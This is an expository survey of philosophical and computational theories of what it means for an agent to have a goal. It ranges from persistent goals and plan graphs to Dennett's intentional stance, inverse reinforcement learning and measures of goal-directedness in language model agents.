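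Giving up a goal is more complicated when agents work together. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, one leading the other home. If each is committed only individually, a leader who realizes they don't know the way may speed off, leaving the other driver puzzled. Even if both are considerate, a driver who has to pull over may worry that the other will wrongly think the driver who stopped now knows the way. In their definition of joint commitment, a member who privately finds that the goal has been achieved or is impossible stops pursuing it but must make this known to the other.

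### Objections to defining intention by persistence

Creel reports three criticisms that Munindar Singh made of Cohen and Levesque's theory. The first concerns a theorem that connects persistent goals with what eventually happens. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps an achievement goal forever.
2. An agent with the persistent goal *p* gives it up only after believing that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.
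3. Suppose the agent never comes to believe that *p* will never be true. It must then come to believe that *p* is true.
4. Suppose also that the agent is never wrong when it believes *p*. Then *p* comes true.

Singh's example is the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If the person with this goal meets the conditions, Kohl will get there, even if neither of them tries to make it happen and Kohl never knows about the goal.

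Cohen and Levesque could reply that the theorem doesn't make the wish a cause of the climb. If Kohl never reaches the summit, one of the premises is false, probably the first, since people can keep idle wishes all their lives. The wish about Kohl is also not an intention in their sense, because an intention has to concern the agent's own actions. But the theorem still predicts success without any premise about trying or being able to succeed. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge a similar weakness in their own result that a blindly committed agent eventually believes it has succeeded. Their proof assumes that agents eventually give up every intention, but it doesn't use the rule that agents act on their intentions.

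Creel replaces the first premise with two assumptions about intention. The first is that agents don't keep an intention forever. The second, which rules out endless procrastination, is that an agent that intends an outcome will eventually have a definite plan it believes will work, unless it first comes to believe the outcome is impossible.

Singh's second criticism is that an agent cannot intend to repeat an action straight away. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes false, and an agent that has just drilled intentionally believes that it has just drilled. Creel's solution is to make every intended action aim at an outcome. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time, so the second intention has a different object from the first. This does not help with an agent that wants exactly the same result twice in a row. Creel accepts this limitation,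 arguing that only agents that respond to their surroundings without reasoning would need to want this, and that a theory of intention is of no use in specifying such agents.

In the third criticism, a cafeteria worker has orders for a tea and a coffee, and picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. Under the definition, the worker intends the whole action "pick up a cup, pour coffee, take it to the table" only if they believe at the start that they are about to do all of it. The worker doesn't believe this of either drink, so whichever one they serve, they haven't carried out an intention to serve it. The stronger definition in *On Acting Together* doesn't help, because it also requires this belief from the first step.

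But Cohen and Levesque can also reply that the worker intends an outcome. The worker believes that some sequence of their own actions will end with coffee on the table, and hasn't ruled out either order of serving. The definition of intending an outcome requires only this beforehand, so the worker doesn't need to know which sequence it will be. Creel's repair is similar. A *weak intention* is a persistent goal to bring something about by one's own actions, with or without a plan, and a *strong intention* adds a particular plan that the agent believes it is now carrying out. The worker has weak intentions to serve both drinks, and forms a strong one when choosing what to pour.

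These replies make the outcome more basic than the action. Creel and colleagues explicitly conclude that an agent should intend an action for what it brings about, not for its own sake, and they add this to the list of things a theory of intention should capture.

### Ranked goals

None of these definitions specifies which goal an agent should give up when two conflict. Levesque and colleagues remark in a footnote that a changing set of priorities would be better than a single reason for dropping a goal. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2005) observed that researchers had studied changes in goals much less than changes in beliefs, and extended an earlier framework for adding goals so that agents could also remove them.

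Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, added the priorities. Their agents have a ranked list of *prioritized goals*, with the most important at level 0. These goals work like desires, so they may conflict and may even be impossible. The agent computes its *chosen goals* from the list as follows:

1. It starts with all the histories that are possible as far as it knows.
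2. It keeps only those that satisfy the goal at level 0. If there are none, it ignores that goal and keeps them all.
3. It does the same at each lower level with the histories that remain.

If *G*ₙ is the set of histories that satisfy the goal at level *n*, and *C*ₙ₋₁ is the set left over from the levels above, then

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∩ *G*ₙ if this set is not empty, and *C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ otherwise.

The chosen goals are whatever is true in all the histories that remain at the end. An ignored goal becomes *inactive* but stays on the list. The agent repeats the calculation whenever something happens.

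In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent has three goals, in order of priority: to always be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and to always be happy. It knows that it can achieve each goal, but that the PhD is incompatible with either of the others. The agent therefore keeps the histories in which it is always rich, ignores the PhD, and keeps those in which it is also always happy. If the agent then loses its money, always being rich becomes impossible. The calculation skips that goal, which is at level 0, and reaches the PhD, which is now compatible with everything above it. Happiness then conflicts with the PhD and becomes inactive. A theory that deleted the PhD at the first conflict could not produce this change.

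The ranking also determines what an agent does when its goals conflict, which the designer had to decide in goal transition systems. For example, a patient may want both a filling and no pain. If the filling ranks higher, the patient goes to the dentist and "no pain" becomes inactive. If the only dentist retires before the patient arrives, the filling becomes impossible and "no pain" becomes active again. If avoiding pain ranks higher, the patient stays at home. Someone still has to supply the ranking, but only once rather than for each conflict.

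Khan and Lespérance's agents are less committed than those with persistent goals. They abandon a chosen goal as soon as a conflicting goal of higher rank becomes achievable, even if the first goal is still possible. The computer scientist who gave up a family reunion for a conference could not have had the reunion as a persistent goal unless that goal depended on a reason that no longer held. In Khan and Lespérance's model, the reunion could have been a chosen goal until the conference invitation arrived.

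Khan and Lespérance's agents maximize utility, as the two say they do, only if each goal matters more than all the lower ones it displaces put together. The agents never give up one important goal to achieve several slightly less important ones. With the numbers used earlier for the patient, a filling worth 8 would outrank avoiding a pain worth −5, but it would also outrank avoiding three such pains, which total −15.

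The chosen goals also include everything the agent knows to be inevitable, as in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Khan and Lespérance therefore define a *primary chosen goal*, which must follow from the agent's goal at a single active level. An inevitable fact doesn't qualify merely because the agent knows it. In the original example, being rich is a primary chosen goal and so is being happy, but being both is not, because it follows only from two levels together.

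## The view that a goal is a place in a plan

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a patient who has chosen the history "go, drill" has 96 achievement goals, one of which is being in pain. But the patient goes to the dentist's in order to have the tooth filled, and does nothing in order to be in pain. On another view, a condition is an agent's goal if the agent does or plans to do something for its sake. On this view, a plan is a graph with links from means to ends, and a goal is a condition with a certain place in the graph.

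This view reduces the patient's 96 goals to two. *Filled* is a goal because the patient has the tooth drilled to achieve it, and *at-dentist* is a goal because drilling requires it. The view that goals are desires excludes *at-dentist*, since the patient doesn't care where they end up.

Desires also cannot explain a choice between equally attractive options. If two doctors' surgeries are equally good and a patient picks one, getting to that one becomes a goal, although the patient never wanted it more than getting to the other. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people often settle on plans in advance, which sometimes involves such a choice, and he regards intentions as typically parts of these plans.

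There is also a practical argument, illustrated by an example in Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*. Someone wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to make it readable only by faculty. A helper who knows the purpose of the request can reply that a faculty-only setting won't keep Tom out, because he is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to system managers. If the setting doesn't exist, the helper can suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory. A helper who considered only the setting, and not its purpose, could give neither answer.

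### Having a plan as a state of mind

Pollack takes from Bratman a distinction between two meanings of "plan". A plan can be either an abstract structure, such as the sequence of actions that STRIPS produces, or a state of mind. The second meaning is more useful for working out what other people are doing, because they may be wrong about the effects of their actions. For example, Pollack might plan to find out how Kathy is feeling by phoning the hospital and asking for her room. If Kathy has already gone home, the plan will fail, but it is still Pollack's plan.

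In Pollack's analysis, an agent has a plan to do β by doing a set of acts if the agent

1. believes that it can perform each act
2. believes that performing them will result in its doing β
3. believes that each act plays a role in its plan
4. intends to perform each act
5. intends to perform them as a way of doing β
6. intends each act to play a role in its plan.

An act can play a role in a plan in two ways. One act *generates* another if the agent does the second by doing the first, as when typing a command deletes a message. An act *enables* generation if it creates the circumstances in which generation will occur, as when selecting the right message first allows the command to delete it. In the dentist example, drilling generates filling the tooth. Going to the dentist's only enables it, since the patient still has to have the tooth drilled after arriving. Pollack's six conditions, as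 stated in words, cover both kinds of act, but the logical formulation covers only "simple plans", in which every act generates another, so it leaves out even "go, drill".

The conditions allow very strange plans. Someone who believes that standing on their head will lead to talking with Kathy can have a plan to talk with her that way. Pollack requires an observer who attributes such a plan to also find a belief that explains why the person expects it to work, for example that Kathy is hanging upside down in gravity boots.

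Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, criticize the analysis for assuming that the agent already knows a complete way to do what it plans to do. In one of their examples, Kate has decided to make mushroom puffs but hasn't chosen a recipe. In another, she has bought an unassembled bicycle, and all she knows about building it is that the box contains instructions. They extend the definition to partial plans, so that Kate can plan to build the bicycle before she has read the instructions. Anyone who defines goals by their places in plans needs this extension, because otherwise Kate would have no goal until she had finished planning.

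### Intentions as separate items

Cohen and Levesque's GOAL operator is defined in a normal modal logic, where an agent with an attitude toward a proposition has the same attitude toward all its logical consequences. For belief, this is a familiar idealization of a perfect reasoner. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, consider it a more serious problem for intention, because even a perfect reasoner doesn't intend every consequence of what it intends.

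Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, rejected normal modal logics for intention and proposed a model that represents the agent's state of mind more directly. Each intention is a separate item called a *scenario*, which is the set of possible worlds in which a given proposition is true. An agent intends *p* only if the scenario for *p* is itself one of these items. If *p* implies *q* but *q* does not imply *p*, the two scenarios are different sets, so the agent can intend *p* without intending *q*. A graph links one intention to another when the agent intends to achieve the second by means of the first.

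Two propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds still have the same scenario, so an agent that intends one also intends the other. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that this is too strong. In their example, a citizen knows that the monarch always spends her taxes on official ceremonies. In every world that fits this custom, she pays her taxes exactly when she funds ceremonies. She intends to pay her taxes but doesn't intend to fund ceremonies. The graph could represent the first intention without the second only if its items were more fine-grained than sets of worlds.

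### From ends to means

Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, use finer items. They treat "Pat flies to Toronto" and "Pat goes to Toronto" as different events, even when the first generates the second. An agent's goals can be events, including its own actions, or states. The central axiom describes how one goal leads to another, and Hobbs and Gordon build it up in stages:

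1. If an agent has a goal, and something would cause that goal to come about, the agent also has the cause as a goal.
2. The agent has to believe that the cause would have this effect. The belief may be false.
3. Wanting the end makes the agent want the means, and the means is then a *subgoal* of the end.
4. All this holds only by default. There may be several ways to achieve the end, and the agent may choose another.

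A similar series of axioms covers conditions that enable an end without causing it. Wanting therefore runs from effects back to what causes or enables them. Flipping a switch makes a light go on, so someone who wants the light on will want to flip the switch. For the patient, wanting a filled tooth leads to wanting the drilling, which leads to wanting to be at the dentist's. Wanting the drilling doesn't lead to wanting the pain, because the pain is an effect of the drilling and does nothing to bring it about.

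Hobbs and Gordon use subgoals to define trying. An agent tries to achieve a goal exactly when it performs an action that is a subgoal of that goal, and performs it because it is a subgoal. Studying for a final exam counts as trying to pass the course if the student studies because it will help them pass.

A simpler definition would require only that the action help bring about the goal. Hobbs and Gordon reject this with the example of Pat, who wants to meet Chris. Pat drives to the grocery store, where Chris happens to be shopping. The drive helps bring about a meeting, but Pat didn't know Chris would be there and wasn't driving there to meet Chris.

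Pat's ignorance alone excludes this case, because something is a subgoal only if the agent believes it will contribute to the goal. A variation shows why the definition also needs the word "because". Suppose Pat knows that Chris shops there on Saturdays, and Pat plans to go there this Saturday to meet Chris. By Saturday, Pat has forgotten about Chris and goes only because there is no milk in the house. The drive is a subgoal of meeting Chris, and Pat performs it, but Pat isn't trying to meet Chris.

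Hobbs and Gordon add that anyone who tries to achieve something performs an action that belongs to a real set of causes for it. This doesn't follow from their definition, which requires only that the person believe the action belongs to such a set. Someone who rubs a useless ointment on their gum, believing it will help, is still trying to stop the toothache.

In this theory, an agent succeeds if its trying causes the goal to come about, and fails if it tries and the goal does not come about. If the agent tries but the goal comes about for another reason, it has neither succeeded nor failed. This is true of a student who studies but scores zero, and passes because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. It is also true of a patient who sets out for the surgery and meets the travelling dentist on the way, at least if setting out had nothing to do with the meeting.

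### Recording the purpose of each step

Planning programs need some of this information too. The causal links that Pollock used to check merged plans also record why each step is in the plan, and he describes their function as "essentially explanatory". In the simplest case, a link has the form

step 1 → subgoal → step 2 → goal,

meaning that step 1 is there to achieve the subgoal, which enables step 2 to achieve the goal. The goal of the whole plan has no later step to serve, so Pollock adds a dummy step called *finish*. Another dummy step, *start*, provides the conditions that are already true. The patient's plan has two links:

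go → *at-dentist* → drill → *filled*

drill → *filled* → finish → *filled*.

Joined together, and without the repetition, they give this graph:

go → *at-dentist* → drill → *filled* → finish.

*Pain* isn't in the graph, although drilling causes it. If the patient's goal were to be in pain, the actions would be the same but the graph would be

go → *at-dentist* → drill → *pain* → finish.

The links distinguish these two patients and are also useful when something goes wrong. If the drill turns out to cause no pain, the first patient can carry on, but the second needs another plan.

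Young and Moore's *DPOCL* applies this idea to a program that plans what to say. If an utterance doesn't have an effect that the speaker intended, the speaker should normally try again. But the speaker may not need to if the effect mattered only as a precondition of a later step that worked anyway. A program can distinguish these cases only if it records what each effect was for.

Their work also suggests why the structure should be a graph and not a tree. In one example, a speaker says that Lucentio has asked for Bianca's hand, that he always thought her the fairest daughter, and that this is also why he chose her as a model for his paintings. The second statement supports both of the others. In a tree, each step serves only one step above it, so the speaker would have to make the second statement twice.

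A link from *start* raises a question that the view has to settle. If the patient is already at the dentist's, the graph becomes

start → *at-dentist* → drill → *filled* → finish.

The drilling still depends on *at-dentist*, but the patient does nothing to achieve it. It would be reasonable to count *at-dentist* as something to maintain until the drilling is done, since the plan will fail if the patient leaves. This sense of "goal" is broader than the original one, in which a goal is something the agent acts for the sake of.

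### Goals that outlive their plans

Many practical agent programs treat a goal as an event that triggers a procedure, which lets them react quickly in a changing environment. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues object in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that these programs have no description of what the procedure is meant to achieve. Without one, a program can't check whether it has achieved a goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals interfere with each other.

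They give each goal a *declarative* part, which describes the state sought, and a *procedural* part, which is a set of plans for reaching it:

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*).

This means "achieve *s* using the plans in *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". Each plan comes with a condition for using it. Requiring a set of plans is meant to stop an agent from adopting goals that it has no way to pursue, such as making the rain stop. The agent then proceeds as follows:

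1. If *s* or *f* is already true, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise, it chooses a plan whose condition is met and carries it out, stopping as soon as *s* or *f* becomes true.
3. If the plan ends and neither is true, it returns to the first step.

In their example, a hungry cat knows that there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once the cat is on the chair, someone moves the chair too far from the table. The cat makes a new plan to go by way of a shelf, finds food on the shelf and eats it there. The cat kept its goal when the first plan failed, and it dropped the second plan halfway through because it had already achieved the goal. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the first plan would have succeeded in getting the cat onto the table, but the cat would still have been hungry and still have had the goal of reaching food.

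This can't happen in a classical planning problem, where a plan that works as described always achieves the goal. When other agents can interfere, a plan can succeed without achieving the goal. The choice of *f* also matters, because if none of the cat's plans leads to food and the cat never concludes that there is no food, it will keep trying forever. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, a later paper that uses the same notation, also lets an agent suspend and resume a goal.

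### The same target with different plans

The cat's change of route is a problem for the view that a goal is simply a place in a plan, because a new plan would seem to give the cat a new goal. Similarly, on this view, two patients who want a filling would have different goals if one went by bus and the other walked.

The best reply is to identify a goal by its content and purpose, leaving out the means. Whichever route the cat takes, it wants to reach food in order to stop being hungry. *Dynamic intention structures I* (Hunsberger and Ortiz, 2008) describes someone who intends to get a car by renting one. If renting proves impossible, this person normally returns to the intention to get a car and looks for another way, such as borrowing one. This changes the links from "get a car" down to its means, but not the links up to its purpose.

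The purpose of a goal affects what an agent does. Suppose two patients both plan to be at the dentist's, one for a filling and the other to have lunch with a friend who works there. If a travelling dentist fills both patients' teeth at home, the first no longer has a reason to go, but the second still does. Their goals have the same content but different places in their plans, which explains why only the first stays at home.

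Winikoff and colleagues also offer a way to describe how much two agents' means have in common. A *necessary* subgoal appears in every plan for a goal, while a *possible* subgoal appears in at least one. For patients who can take the bus or walk to the dentist's, being at the dentist's is a necessary subgoal and being on the bus is only a possible one. If two goals have conflicting necessary subgoals, the agent has to choose between them. If only possible subgoals conflict, the agent may be able to achieve both goals with a different plan. For example, a cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table can do both if it eats the food on the table, but eating the food on the shelf would create a conflict.

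### Goals with nothing above them

The patient goes to the dentist's for the sake of the filling, but nothing in the graph explains what the filling is for. The link to *finish* is there only because someone gave the planner that goal. Any other proposition could take its place. "The surgery is on the high street" is already true, so the null plan gives it the graph

start → *the surgery is on the high street* → finish.

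Requiring the agent to do something for the sake of its goal would exclude this. But it would also exclude the goal of a patient who stays at home to avoid pain, unless staying at home counts as doing something.

Hobbs and Gordon reply that every agent has the same single goal at the top, which they call "Thriving". More specific goals arise from the agent's beliefs about what will make it thrive. They adopt this assumption because it is convenient: nobody has to explain where each separate goal comes from, only how the agent thinks it contributes to thriving. They deliberately leave thriving undefined because people disagree about it so much. A soldier may believe they thrive when their country does, and a religious ascetic may believe they thrive by living in pain.

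Almost nothing could count as evidence against the theory. When someone acts against their own interests, Hobbs and Gordon regard the action as part of a plan based on false beliefs about thriving. Thriving also doesn't settle conflicts between goals. In their theory, one goal is more important than another if the second contributes to thriving only through the first, because the agent would have to replan more if the first failed. This ranks getting a filling above getting to the dentist's, but it doesn't rank a filling against the absence of pain, since each contributes to thriving separately. Hobbs and Gordon acknowledge that the problem of priorities remains, but they treat it as part of constructing the plan.

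A more modest reply is that the graph defines subgoals and something else supplies the goals at the top. In Pollock's agents, for example, the final goals depend on what the agent values, and links record everything done for their sake. This answers the objection, but it means a place in a plan is only part of what a goal is.

### Defining goals and plans in terms of each other

Defining a goal as a place in a plan is circular if a plan is defined as a set of steps towards a goal. Pollack's third and sixth conditions for having a plan also seem circular, since they use the words "its plan".

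Pollack can avoid that circle because generation and enablement are relations between acts, and explaining them doesn't require the idea of a plan. In the logical version, an agent has a simple plan if it believes it can perform each act and that each one generates the next, and if it intends each act and intends to do each one by doing the one before. This definition doesn't use the words "plan" or "goal", but "intends to do one thing by doing another" already contains the relation between means and ends that the graph was supposed to explain. The links also need explaining. Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, complain that researchers had said little about what it means for one part of a plan to belong under another.

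One solution, used by Rao and Georgeff, is to treat intention as a basic notion and define plans and subgoals in terms of it. Hobbs and Gordon often leave their concepts undefined and instead write axioms that limit what the concepts could mean. "Goal" and "subgoal" can then appear in each other's axioms without harm, much as "point" and "line" do in geometry.

Axioms of this kind can fit things that nobody would normally say have goals. Hobbs and Gordon note that people can treat a tree as having the goal of growing and reproducing, or a volcano as having the goal of erupting, and then describe what each part does as a subgoal. They allow for this by positing a hypothetical agent that has the goal. But a graph of means and ends looks the same whether the agent is real or hypothetical, so it can't show whether the goals in it belong to anyone.

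## The view that a goal is ascribed to explain behaviour

On the last of the five views, a system has a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal predicts its behaviour well, whatever is inside the system. There is no further question of whether the goal really belongs to it.

The best-known defence of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent and proceeds as follows:

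1. Work out what the agent ought to believe, which is mainly the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and goes on to whatever they believe is a means to these.
3. Predict that it will do what furthers its goals in the light of its beliefs.

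An observer who knows that a patient has a bad tooth and that there is a dentist nearby can predict that the patient will visit one, without knowing anything about the patient's brain. For Dennett, having a belief or desire consists only in its being part of the interpretation that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

Dennett argues that goals are more than a convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the phone, says "Oh, hello dear", and asks the caller, who is bringing the boss home, to pick up some wine on the way. A human who overhears this predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can make the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles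 away. They also miss the fact that countless other combinations of movements would have brought the same car to the same drive. Dennett concludes that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett also raises the objection that a lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern stays put, as this interpretation predicts. Dennett replies that the interpretation gives us no predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit.

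### Every behaviour is optimal for some reward

The lectern has a mathematical counterpart. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. The behaviour is a *policy* π, which specifies an action π(*s*) for every state *s*, and a reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each state. Two reward functions fit any policy at all:

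- *R*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every state and action. All policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise. This rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does, so π earns the maximum at every step.

With the second kind of reward, a patient who has a tooth filled earns a point for going to the dentist and a point for the drilling, and a patient who stays at home earns a point each time they wait. Every agent then has a goal, whatever it does, so ascribing the goal doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. The definition that counts any proposition a plan makes true as its goal has the same problem.

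One might hope to exclude such answers by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails if the agent may be irrational. They explain a policy by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *p* is a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π. Three pairs always fit:

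| How the agent chooses | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, and these three contain little else, so they are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human biases would need much more information. They prove that reversing both parts of a pair gives another pair of about the same complexity. So the hypothesis that the patient hates fillings and always acts as if they wanted one is about as simple as the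 hypothesis that the patient wants a filling and acts accordingly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Dennett's method makes such an assumption, because it starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards only where necessary. This excludes the patient who hates fillings, but not an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does, since that agent is perfectly rational. Once rationality is assumed, a penalty for complexity can help, because "a filled tooth" is usually shorter than a list of what the patient does in every state. The penalty cannot exclude the constant reward, because hardly any reward is simpler. The problem with the constant reward is that it is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer cannot use it to predict what the agent will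 do.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The candidate goal is a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a value. The measure compares how well *U* predicts an agent's decisions with how well blind guessing does:

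1. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of predictions, from an agent that pursues *U* perfectly to one that hardly manages to.
2. Pick the policy π′ from this range that best predicts what the agent actually does.
3. Subtract the score for guessing, which gives all the available actions the same probability.

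For an agent that follows policy π, the formula is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, *d* is the action it takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *k* is the number of actions available. E is the average over the behaviour that π produces.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction is also that the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average score, using natural logarithms, is

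0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The measure automatically excludes a constant reward. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random one amounts to blind guessing, so the score is zero. The measure doesn't automatically exclude a reward for doing whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any agent with a deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions. They therefore let the user choose which variables the utility depends on, so the user can leave the actions out. They say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces, for the same reason.

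The dentist example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose drilling away from the dentist's does nothing, and the patient picks one of the three actions at each of two steps, which gives nine possible sequences. If *m* of them achieve a goal, the best prediction for a patient who always achieves it assigns equal probability to each of those *m*, so the score is log(9/*m*).

| What the patient does | Candidate goal | Sequences that achieve it | MEG |
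|---|---|---|---|
| Go, drill | A filled tooth | 1 | 2.20 |
| Go, drill | Pain | 1 | 2.20 |
| Wait, wait | No pain | 8 | 0.12 |
| Wait, wait | Being at home at the end | 4 | 0.81 |
| Wait, wait | Having waited twice | 1 | 2.20 |

The patient who has the tooth drilled scores as highly for wanting pain as for wanting a filling, because no action in the model produces one without the other. They would also score 2.20 for wanting to *avoid* pain, because MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and someone who always gets the worst result is as predictable as someone who always gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could instead be negative for an agent that does worse than chance.

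The patient who stays at home to avoid pain scores almost nothing for that goal, since eight of the nine sequences achieve it. "Being at home" is a narrower target and fits better, even if the patient has no particular wish to be there. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated agent crossing a grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the region that counted as the goal, the agent's score for its true reward fell. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

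### Whether the measure is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their technical objections use variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze has no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They call the definition too permissive, since under it any agent seems to be directed at things it cannot affect.

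But MEG is zero in both cases, provided that the utility depends only on getting the cheese or reaching the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote for the case without cheese, and object that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. That is true, but when the score is zero, none of them counts as directed at the goal. A mouse desperate for cheese also scores zero in a maze without any, which is a different limitation. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of result because they regard the score as a measure of evidence, and a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the technical problems could easily be solved. They mention a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, which first estimates what an agent is capable of and then measures how far it uses those capabilities for the task.

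They consider the conceptual problems more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind. Likewise, if a dentist offered an anaesthetic, an observer could find out whether the patient wants the filling or the pain. But each test leaves finer distinctions unresolved, and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

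Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that move at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. MEG relies on causal diagrams in which influence never runs in a circle, but here each mouse's decision influences the other's. Game theory can deal with such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that the measure will work outside small examples, though a quantity can be hard to compute and still be objective.

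They conclude that a score measures only how a system relates to the framework used to model it, and that several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well. Dennett had already accepted the second point, but he held that when two rival interpretations of a person are about equally good and better than any others, that is itself a fact about the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents treat human overrides, answers the charge of subjectivity by pointing out that the measure makes the interpretation explicit, so anyone can check the score once the observer has fixed the model, the variables and the candidate goals. The paper concedes that a high score shows only that some utility function fits the behaviour, not that this function is the agent's own.

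The disagreement is limited, because Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat such measures as useful tools if users state the assumptions behind them and apply the measures in suitable settings. For safety testing, they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations with other agents, where researchers can look for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal.

Some newer tests do measure persistence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of the test grades whether a system forms and keeps a stable goal. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. This is closer to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals than to Dennett's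 view, because an agent can be highly predictable and still drop its goal as soon as someone asks it to.

### Looking inside the system

If an agent's behaviour fits two candidate goals equally well, an observer might look for the goal inside the agent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats goals as mental representations that control behaviour and can be combined. For example, someone with the goals "run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" can combine them into "run the Boston marathon without getting injured". On this account, an agent has a goal whether or not the goal helps anyone predict what the agent will do.

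Dennett also thought that a system's internal structure mattered. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its internal states makes them about temperature. If it could also see people shivering, order fuel and check the weather stripping, it would need a much more complicated interior, which could do far fewer other jobs. If a few beliefs and desires predict a system's varied behaviour, this therefore limits what can be inside it, although it doesn't specify the mechanism.

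Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can identify a system's goals by examining its mechanism, for two reasons. Systems with very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so what an observer learns from one may not apply to another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may have learned to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow.

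Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and the program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because sorting data points into two classes is a poor example of pursuing a goal. They acknowledge that the result may also partly reflect the kind of program they used. They also examined only the networks' fixed weights, not their *activations*, the values a network computes as it works.

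In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated towards a goal square on grids written out as text. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door to open, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the runs in which it picked up a useless key might have ascribed to it the goal of collecting keys.

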